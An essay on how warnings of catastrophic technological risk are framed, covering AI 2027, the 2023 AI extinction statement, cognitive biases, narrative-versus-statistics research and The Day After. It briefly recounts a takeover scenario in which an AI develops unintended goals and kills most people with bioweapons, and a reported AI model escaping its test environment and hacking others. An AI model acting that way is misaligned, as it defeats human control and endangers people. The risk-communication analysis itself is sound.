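# Framing Warnings of Catastrophic Technological Risk for the Public and Policymakers

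## What has to be decided when warning of a technological catastrophe?

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Anyone warning of such a risk has to decide what to say, how to present it and when.

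People warning about AI have made these choices very differently. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with specific dates, in which a fictional American company automates its own research in 2027 and its systems acquire goals that nobody intended. In the darker of its two endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), by contrast, presents a single sentence endorsed by prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, stating that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the story, the sentence gives no year, country, weapon or culprit, so a reader who finds the whole story far-fetched could still sign it.

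*AI 2027* is a vivid scenario, a concrete story with actors, dates and events that shows how a catastrophe could unfold. The 2023 sentence is a precise statement, a short text that makes the most important claims exactly, with little or no story. Their writers had different obstacles in mind. Eli Lifland complained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The preamble to the 2023 sentence, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, is about how difficult it is to voice worries about the most severe risks at all.

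Framing is choosing which aspects of a risk to put first and how to word them, without changing the underlying facts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on how far to trust developers' arguments that their systems are safe, gives a simple example. A harm with a 10% chance of happening has a 90% chance of not happening, and the two wordings may leave different impressions. The communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing more broadly, in a passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy. Entman locates frames in the sender, the text, the audience and the surrounding culture. The last two matter for AI because many people have seen a film about a machine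 uprising long before any scientist warns them of one.

Comparing a story with a single sentence means comparing their claims as well as their framing, though. *AI 2027* contains claims about China, robot factories and the speed of research that nobody asserts by signing the 2023 sentence.

Writers must also decide when to publish a warning. If they wait until it is finished, it may reach people after the important decisions have been made, but an early version may be wrong and need correcting in front of readers who remember it. Provisional publication means releasing a warning or explanation that its writers consider unfinished, usually labelled as such. Daniel Kokotajlo did something like this in 2021 with the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had planned to extend its predictions to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and beyond,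 but he "chickened out" and published the part that ran to 2026, as he recalled when announcing the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2027*.

### What makes these risks hard to convey

Most warnings rely on a precedent. People who live on a fault line know what an earthquake does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that even warnings of nuclear war had one. When the film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack in 1983, viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. An AI takeover has no precedent, so people picture it through films like *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these associations make a serious argument sound like a film plot.

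The lack of a precedent also affects how people reason. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of argument, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial are delaying work on AI safety, partly because there has been no past catastrophe. They may be right about how people react. But the lack of a past catastrophe is weak evidence for or against the danger itself, because most of these warnings are about systems far more capable than people at everything, and those systems do not exist yet.

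The length of the causal chain also matters. A nuclear exchange needs little explaining, but in *AI 2027* the route to disaster runs through automated coding, much faster AI research, unintended goals, a race with China that makes a pause look too risky, deployment across government and the military, and a robot build-up, all before anyone dies. Even if each step is plausible, the whole sequence can be improbable. If six steps each had an 80% chance of happening, given the steps before them, the probability of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who rejects one step may also reject the general danger, although other routes could lead to the same end. Several steps also involve compounding, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which Trippenbach and colleagues think is one reason such scenarios feel unrealistic.

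Experts disagree about the odds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. Nobody can settle the matter by counting past cases, as an insurer would for house fires, so the odds remain largely unknown. A communicator who gives one figure conceals the disagreement, but one who gives the full range may sound as if nobody knows the odds.

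In warnings of extinction, the victims are only a number. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide became a news story about AI chatbots and led to a lawsuit. Any parent can imagine that loss. They attribute the difference to the self-reference effect, in which people remember and engage with information they can connect to their own lives, and to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that the heuristic can mislead, since one well-known death may make such deaths seem more common than they are.

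### The outcomes a message can have

People who ask whether a warning "worked" may mean any of six things.

| Outcome | What changes | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the warning or look for more | News coverage, web searches |
| Understanding | People can restate the claim and the reasons for it | Questions about the content |
| Judged probability | The chance people give to the catastrophe | A percentage, or a choice among ranges |
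| Concern | How much the risk worries people | A rating scale |
| Policy support | Willingness to back a particular measure | Agreement with a proposal |
| Action | People sign, write, donate or vote | Counted acts, or stated intentions |

Concern is easy to confuse with salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Someone can tell a pollster they are very worried about AI and still rank it well below rent and hospital waiting times. Mobilisation means getting concerned people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

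People can skip some of the six outcomes and stop at any of them, so a campaign cannot assume that achieving one will lead to the next. A voter who has never thought about the probability of extinction may support compulsory testing of AI systems because they generally distrust technology companies. Another may put the risk at 70% but take no action, believing that nothing can be done. Understanding the argument can even reduce concern, if the reader finds it weaker than they had assumed.

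In some cases, a warning that attracts attention may be less likely to be believed. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by minimising or rejecting them. If that applies here, the boldest line in a warning could be the one that people notice and then reject. Approval is also a poor guide to whether a warning has persuaded people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which people came to think better of a message without necessarily changing their attitudes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns against merely stating that a risk exists, because this ignores how the audience receives the message and whether anyone behaves differently afterwards.

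### Four kinds of evidence

A randomised message experiment assigns people to different messages by chance and compares their answers or actions. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in age, politics and prior worry, so a later difference between them most likely comes from what they read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), AI experts read one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older piece by Bill Joy about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED news article on AI that avoids both AGI and existential risk, was the baseline. Without it, researchers could compare the warnings with one another but could not tell whether any of them changed what people thought or did.

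Such an experiment can show that two texts had different effects, but it cannot by itself show which feature caused the difference. Russell's excerpt and Aschenbrenner's scenario differ in author, tone and argument as well as vividness, so isolating vividness requires two versions of a text that differ in nothing else. Finding no effect is also ambiguous, because the questions may not be sensitive enough to detect a small change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) addresses this by adding a "Doomsday" packet of alarming articles to check whether a single reading session can shift answers detectably at all. Even a clear result describes people who have read one message on its own, whereas in public debate opponents reply. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a systematic review of experiments on public support for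 policies, concludes that current studies do not allow an estimate of effects when several messages compete.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the same people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke and took questions for about an hour. Matching each person's two answers shows whose answers changed and in which direction. The survey had no comparable group that stayed away, but this is a less serious problem than its other limitations, because news is unlikely to change many minds within an hour. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and only 89 of the roughly 180 people who came could be matched across both surveys. People who have just heard a speaker argue a case may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous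 poll. Finally, the survey offered only seven ranges of probability as answers, so a move of one step could mean about 5 percentage points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle.

MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions with four messages apiece, seeing each message a little over three times on average. If someone picks A as best and D as worst out of A, B, C and D, the researcher learns the order of every pair except B and C from just two choices. The method also prevents respondents from rating everything highly. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) found that people's preferences stay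 more consistent on a repeat test with this method than when they rank a list.

But the scores are relative, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people and the highest-ranked may persuade hardly anyone. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, a survey of British eating habits, similarly cautions that a low-ranked motive is less important than the others on offer but not necessarily unimportant. Market researchers sometimes address this with an anchor question, which asks whether the respondent would actually buy any of the options. With three messages per theme, a single clumsily worded one can also lower the theme's average.

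A deeper problem is that MaxDiff records people's opinions about messages. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make respondents most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people may not do what they predict they will. People are also bad at judging what persuades others. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study in which campaign professionals and ordinary people both did barely better than chance.

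In a dial test, members of a focus group continuously rate a speech or script as they hear it. Unlike a single rating at the end, this shows a speechwriter the line at which listeners lost patience. The method is good for drafting but poor for estimating how many people a script would persuade. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious gives no sample size and mentions no control group. Between the rounds, the firm replaced warnings from technology executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. It also rewrote another argument and added an open acknowledgement that the subject sounds like science fiction. The full extent of the OpenAI incident became public in the same weeks, but most participants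 had not heard of it before their session, so the news is a less likely explanation for any difference between the rounds. Because the firm changed several parts of the script between rounds, the tests cannot separate the effects of each change.

### The public and policymakers

Most members of the public come across a warning in passing and never have to decide anything about it. A minister or legislator may have only a few minutes for it, but has staff who can check the claims and find weak points in a long scenario. Policymakers are also limited by party positions, budgets, legal powers and what a rival country will do in the meantime, whether or not the warning is true. A policymaker who fully believes the warning may still do nothing because no feasible measure is available or too few colleagues would vote for it. How likely people think the catastrophe is and how much it concerns them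 are therefore less useful for predicting what a policymaker will do than what a voter will do. For a policymaker, "action" means a hearing, a bill or a budget line.

A warning can reach policymakers directly or through the public. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that policymakers in democracies respond to public demand, at least from constituencies they need, but that elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome on issues that get little public attention. Warning policymakers directly may therefore matter more when voters are focused on something else. The two audiences also often need different forms of warning, which is why *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* separates technical review, regulatory communication and public communication.

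Officials can also take part in a scenario as an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises for 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts, built around the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Unlike readers of a story, participants have to work out a response. Whether they later behave differently at work is a separate question that a survey of the general public cannot answer.

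## How does a vivid story change how likely people think an event is?

Research on the availability heuristic began with Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because "kitchen" comes to mind more easily than "ask". In another experiment, people listened to recordings of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who compared the numbers, 80 wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names was the larger group.

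The heuristic usually works, since common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, describes an example in an essay also titled *Availability*. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, although disease causes about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide is twice as common.

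There has never been an accidental nuclear war, so people can't judge its likelihood by counting past examples. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that for events like this, people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event, then judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the story is or how easily it came to mind. If they can't think of a story, they treat the event as practically impossible. One compelling story can be enough to make it seem probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought many readers would have noticed this after watching a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war, but they had no data on the film and presented this part of their paper as speculation.

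By the same reasoning, people should underrate dangers they have never seen. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates in which flood plain managers seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Anyone warning about an unprecedented technology has to contend with both errors, because the audience may underestimate the risk when they can't picture it and overestimate it after hearing a vivid story.

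Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, directly tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but did not change the win–loss record they predicted.

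Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the event they had imagined, and this had no additional effect on how likely they thought it was. This is awkward for scenario writers, because the explanation is the part that ought to persuade. But the experiments were small, and they compared students who imagined opposite outcomes, so they don't show how much imagining a Carter victory raised expectations that Carter would win and how much imagining a Ford victory lowered them.

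### Absorption and individual victims

Besides picturing a story's ending, readers may become so absorbed that they stop noticing the room around them and stop looking for objections. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) calls this absorption "transportation" and measures it with 15 questions about things such as mental images, emotion and mind-wandering.

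In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students then estimated how often people are stabbed to death in the United States and how likely a fatal stabbing is at an Ohio mall. The story gives no figures for either. On an index combining the two answers, the more absorbed half of the students scored 11.35 and the less absorbed half 10.26, a difference of about one answer option.

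Absorption in a story probably affects belief, at least a little. Green and Brock tested whether people who already thought the world was violent simply found the story more gripping. They used another 50 people, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and beliefs in line with the story weakened too.

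Green and Brock also told some readers that the story came from a fiction magazine and others that it was a newspaper report. The label made almost no difference to absorption or belief. Among readers who remembered the label correctly, the fiction group gave higher estimates of violence than the newspaper group (11.55 against 10.37). Readers may well update their beliefs even when a story is labeled as fiction.

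Many vivid stories also focus on one person. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help one named person than to help many people described only by statistics. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and people who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story.

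This effect now looks fragile. A 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies, found an average correlation of only about 0.05, and a large replication of the Rokia experiment in 2023 found no difference. These experiments also measured how much money people gave, not how likely they thought an event was. A named victim could make people care more about a danger without making them think it any more likely, so naming one may do little for a campaign that wants to change how likely people think extinction is.

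### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. Every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters for this error in July 1982, at a congress in Istanbul, and published the results in 1983. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 0.14%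 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

Students made the same mistake. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood.

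Tversky and Kahneman think that when people judge how likely it is that an invasion and a break in relations will both happen, they drift towards the easier question of how likely a break would be if there were an invasion. That probability is much higher, and it raises their estimate for the pair. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since it found that an extra detail misleads people most when it looks like a cause. When 115 students compared two statements about a randomly chosen man, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, 29% made the same error.

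A story also raises estimates more if it gives a cause readers would not have thought of themselves. In a problem about a man under police investigation, students ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more probable than "killed one of his employees". The effect was smaller when the forecasters in Istanbul considered a 30% fall in American oil consumption. They put its probability at 0.22% alone and 0.36% together with a sharp rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller because anyone who imagines such a fall thinks of prices anyway.

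Some psychologists doubt that the fallacy is deep-seated. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies (how many people out of a hundred) instead of probabilities. But changing the wording alone does not always help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students for percentages of men in a health survey, 65% still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. People reading a catastrophe scenario also rarely have someone to rephrase it as a frequency.

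### Long chains and many routes

If a story has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. A seventh such step lowers that to 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Even if each of the seven steps has a 90% chance, the chance of the whole chain is only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A reader who finds each step likely can therefore finish the story fairly convinced of something that, by the reader's own estimates, will probably not happen.

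In a 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases and global catastrophes, Yudkowsky wrote that people overestimate the chance that seven likely events will all occur and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven unlikely events will. In an earlier essay on what he called burdensome details, he advised readers to feel each added detail as a weight on the story and to ask what evidence supports that detail in particular. This is good advice for checking a forecast, though it is hard to follow while enjoying a story.

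The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related error good-story bias. Most of what people see and read about the future is entertainment, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good entertainment. Films often show heroes defeating an invasion of monsters or robots. They hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, because there would be little to watch. Bostrom suggests assigning less probability to dramatic risks and more to dull ones, which he thinks could raise the total probability of catastrophe. Someone who cites good-story bias to dismiss AI takeover because it resembles a film therefore leaves out the part of his argument about duller risks.

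But a scenario's writers may intend it as one example from a large class of paths, not as a forecast of the exact course of events. The class can be probable even if each path is improbable, just as a careful plan may be likely to fail even if each way it could fail is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman criticised scenarios in general because people who think in stories tend to favour a single chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. On this view, people who judge the probability of extinction by one scenario could easily underestimate it.

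In the seven-step example, suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening, but whenever one fails, something else has a 50% chance of having the same effect. If the race with China never happens, for instance, competition between American companies might rush developers just as much. Each step or its substitute then has a 90% chance of happening, and the chance of reaching the end rises from 21% to 48%.

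Multiplying step by step can also go wrong when the probability given to each step doesn't take the earlier steps into account. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be better than even. Yudkowsky has used this example to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

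The reply that "the details could differ" is limited because some steps have no substitute. If nobody ever builds AI that is far more capable than people, every scenario that depends on such a system fails, and a hundred of them together are no more likely than that one step. A critic of a scenario should therefore look for a step that all the routes need, and a defender should be able to name some of the other routes, since saying only that the details could differ does not show how many there are.

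### Stories against statistics

In pooled experiments, the persuasive advantage of stories over numbers has been small and has depended on what researchers measured, although all of these mechanisms suggest that stories should persuade better. An early meta-analysis of 15 investigations by Allen et al. found that statistics persuaded slightly better, with a correlation of 0.101. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (2015), which pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a correlation of 0.063 in favour of narratives, or less than half a percent of the variation in people's responses. Audio and video narratives had a significant effect in that analysis, but printed ones did not.

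*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio, and analyzed two kinds of comparison separately. In 63 of the experiments, researchers compared people who received a story with people who received an unrelated message or none at all. In the other 14, they compared a story with a non-narrative message that had equivalent content. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

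| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one | Story against equivalent non-narrative message |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.316 (0.082 to 0.550) | 0.008 (−0.322 to 0.339) |
| Attitudes | 0.276 (0.149 to 0.404) | 0.444 (−0.541 to 1.429) |
| Intentions | 0.299 (0.114 to 0.484) | 0.107 (−0.251 to 0.466) |
| Behaviour | 0.210 (0.008 to 0.411) | 0.142 (−0.158 to 0.442) |
| Priorities | 0.163 (−0.129 to 0.455) | No studies |
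| All outcomes, including perceived norms | 0.236 (0.139 to 0.332) | 0.231 (−0.133 to 0.595) |

Stories clearly have an effect, but it is much less certain that they have a larger effect than a plain message. Every interval in the right-hand column includes zero, and the estimate for beliefs is almost exactly zero. The row on priorities, which comes closest to measuring salience, rests on only four studies. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of a story may be that people choose to watch it at all. None of their experiments could test this, because participants could not choose which message to see or decline both. The left-hand column probably also overstates the effect of stories outside the laboratory, since the average effect was 0.322 in laboratory experiments but 0.112 in field experiments, where the interval included zero.

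Other meta-analyses also found no advantage for stories in changing beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that in health campaigns, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, compared single messages across 14 studies and found that narratives had more influence on attitudes and intentions, with no difference on beliefs. The two results conflict on attitudes but both show a narrative advantage on intentions. Neither favours a story over a clear statement of the evidence for changing how likely people think an event is.

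Catastrophic risk might be an exception because the threat is so severe. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally, and that statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low. Extinction is a severe threat, but many people feel it as remote and impersonal, so it isn't obvious which finding applies. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives about the environment raised both perceived risk and intentions to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. This is probably the closest match to a technological warning, though perceived risk can include how bad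 people think an event would be as well as how likely they think it is.

*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), the newest overview, covers 30 systematic reviews. Narratives were more persuasive overall, but the evidence was mixed when they were compared with statistics. Most of this research concerns familiar subjects such as cancer screening, vaccination and prejudice. People already know that cancer exists and roughly how it kills, so these experiments provide little evidence about stories meant to explain how an unfamiliar danger could arise. Tests of vivid AI scenarios provide more direct evidence.

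Stories seem to affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people information about products either as a statistic summarising many reviews or as a story about one review. According to a summary by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, 984 people in the main experiment stated their beliefs immediately and again a day later. The statistics changed beliefs more at first, but after a day their effect had shrunk by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories. On those figures, a story needs only about 40% of a statistic's initial effect to match it a day later.

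The effect of stories over longer periods is less clear. Oschatz and Marker found that narratives kept their advantage in changing attitudes and intentions at later measurements, when they also did better at changing behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 immediately and 0.199 after delays of a week to two years. But the two averages came from different experiments, and almost every study that measured the same story's effect both early and late found that it declined. Reading a scenario once may still have an effect months later, though probably a smaller one than at first.

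### When added detail is honest

The objection to vivid stories is that they can raise belief without adding evidence. Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer who guesses at the motive can make a case more convincing, although the guess can only make the full account less probable. They quote Pooh-Bah, the official in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*, who adds such details to make believable "an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

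A scenario can still stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set limits on its probability. Someone may think AI takeover is practically impossible because they cannot see how software would gain control of anything physical. A story in which governments hand over their robot factories to AI gives them a mechanism. If the mechanism is realistic, the reader has learned something and should raise their estimate.

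In the Istanbul experiment, forecasters who saw only the question about diplomatic relations may not have thought of an invasion, even though Poland was under martial law in the summer of 1982. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that when the detailed estimate is higher than the bare one, at least one of them must be wrong, but logic alone can't show which. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and then gives one particular story of such a catastrophe a 3% chance. They could raise the first number or lower the second, and only evidence about the steps in the story can settle which is right.

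One way to sort the details in a story is to remove or change each one and see whether the argument gets weaker. If *AI 2027* left out the robot build-up, readers would no longer know how the AI could manage without people. If it moved the release of the biological weapons from mid-2030 to early 2031, readers would have just as much reason to believe the story. The date may still be useful, since a dated story is easier to check against later events. But it shouldn't make the catastrophe seem more likely, and a careful writer would want to know whether it does.

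Readers are not good at this sorting themselves, and a correction may come too late. In online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but false stories had a substantial effect. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, adds that the effect was particularly strong for emotional narratives. A writer can more or less take back a wrong figure, but taking back a vivid story seems to be much harder.

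A vivid story may sway people even when the statistics are printed beside it. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, people read figures on how well vitamin B-12 injections work. An anecdote about a patient the injections had helped made no difference, but one about a patient they had not helped made people discount the figures. If that holds more widely, people are most likely to discount statistics when a story describes a bad outcome, as warnings of catastrophe do.

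A story doesn't always push people towards a conclusion, however. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* compared narrative and non-narrative texts about whether to license a product called BenoZenad. Average support was slightly higher among people who read the non-narrative text (63) than among those who read the narrative one (58). But a plain style isn't necessarily neutral. Banerjee and Momsen (2025) found that climate messages in an unscientific style changed beliefs more than messages in a scientific one, though neither style significantly changed behaviour.

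Writers are less likely to mislead people if they state how likely they think the general outcome is, separately from the story, and if they tell more than one story. Tversky and Kahneman thought that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, especially those that end differently. The two endings of *AI 2027* only partly help, because both follow from the same first half.

Honesty depends on what readers come to believe as well as on whether each sentence is defensible. A writer who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance but knowingly leaves readers believing it has a 50% chance has misled them, even if every page is labeled fiction. Leaving out the story can also mislead readers, because those who cannot picture how the catastrophe could happen may put its chance near zero, which the writer thinks is too low.

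## What have detailed catastrophe scenarios achieved?

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear war. According to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, it drew the largest audience of any television film up to then. It follows people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, through the missile strikes and the radiation sickness, hunger and summary executions that come after. The film does not make clear who started the war. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who had the idea, wanted to show what would happen to ordinary people rather than in the president's bunker.

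Both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected the film to change minds. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives warned of mass hysteria, and counsellors stood by to take calls from distressed viewers. One operator in Washington said they had anticipated a panic, but few people called.

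### What the film changed

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They found no real change in views on armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and saw no new movement forming. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support, as presidents often do in a crisis. Overpeck mentions another poll, reported in *Time*, in which people who had seen the film were more favourable to Reagan's nuclear policy and thought war less likely.

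But Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found substantial effects when they surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Respondents' feelings about nuclear war, its salience to them and their estimates of its probability had all changed. They rated their chances of survival lower, were less keen to survive and felt less able to do anything to prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Steyaert (1985) had predicted that viewers would become less likely to take part, reasoning that the film would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat.

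These results conflict less than they seem to. People can become more frightened and more willing to act without changing their minds about arms policy, and Schofield and Pavelchak point out that most of the published polls had asked about policy. The studies also began at different times. People had already seen weeks of magazine covers and arguments about the film by the evening of the broadcast, so a survey that began that evening could detect only what the film itself added. A survey that began two weeks earlier would also pick up the effects of some of the publicity and any other news from those weeks.

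Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared across their whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. They concluded that the controversy had contributed to the film's effect. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate that effect, because non-viewers had also been exposed to the film through newspapers and conversation. But unrelated news could have produced the same pattern, and without a group exposed to neither the film nor the controversy, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

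Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans already backed a mutual freeze. Most of them didn't write to their representatives, join groups or sign petitions, and Fiske found no evidence that they expected such acts to have any effect. The freeze movement therefore needed people to believe that acting was worthwhile, and according to Schofield and Pavelchak's evidence, that belief weakened after the film.

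### Reagan and the film

The boldest claims for the film *The Day After* concern its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, more than a month before the public did. Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, links the film to what historians call "Reagan's Reversal", his turn towards better relations with the Soviet Union, and says that the film's effects and aftermath made the world safer for a time.

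In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, Reagan called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over". His administration would present it as a reason to continue its existing policy.

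Straight after ABC broadcast *The Day After*, Secretary of State George Shultz told the network's viewers that preventing nuclear war had been the basis of American policy for decades. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016) describes a wider campaign in which the White House worked with private conservative organisations to turn the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent it, a question that suited supporters of a strong deterrent. The campaign may help to explain why Reagan gained support, but Crossen and colleagues' surveys were over by the end of the first evening, before most of the later coverage.

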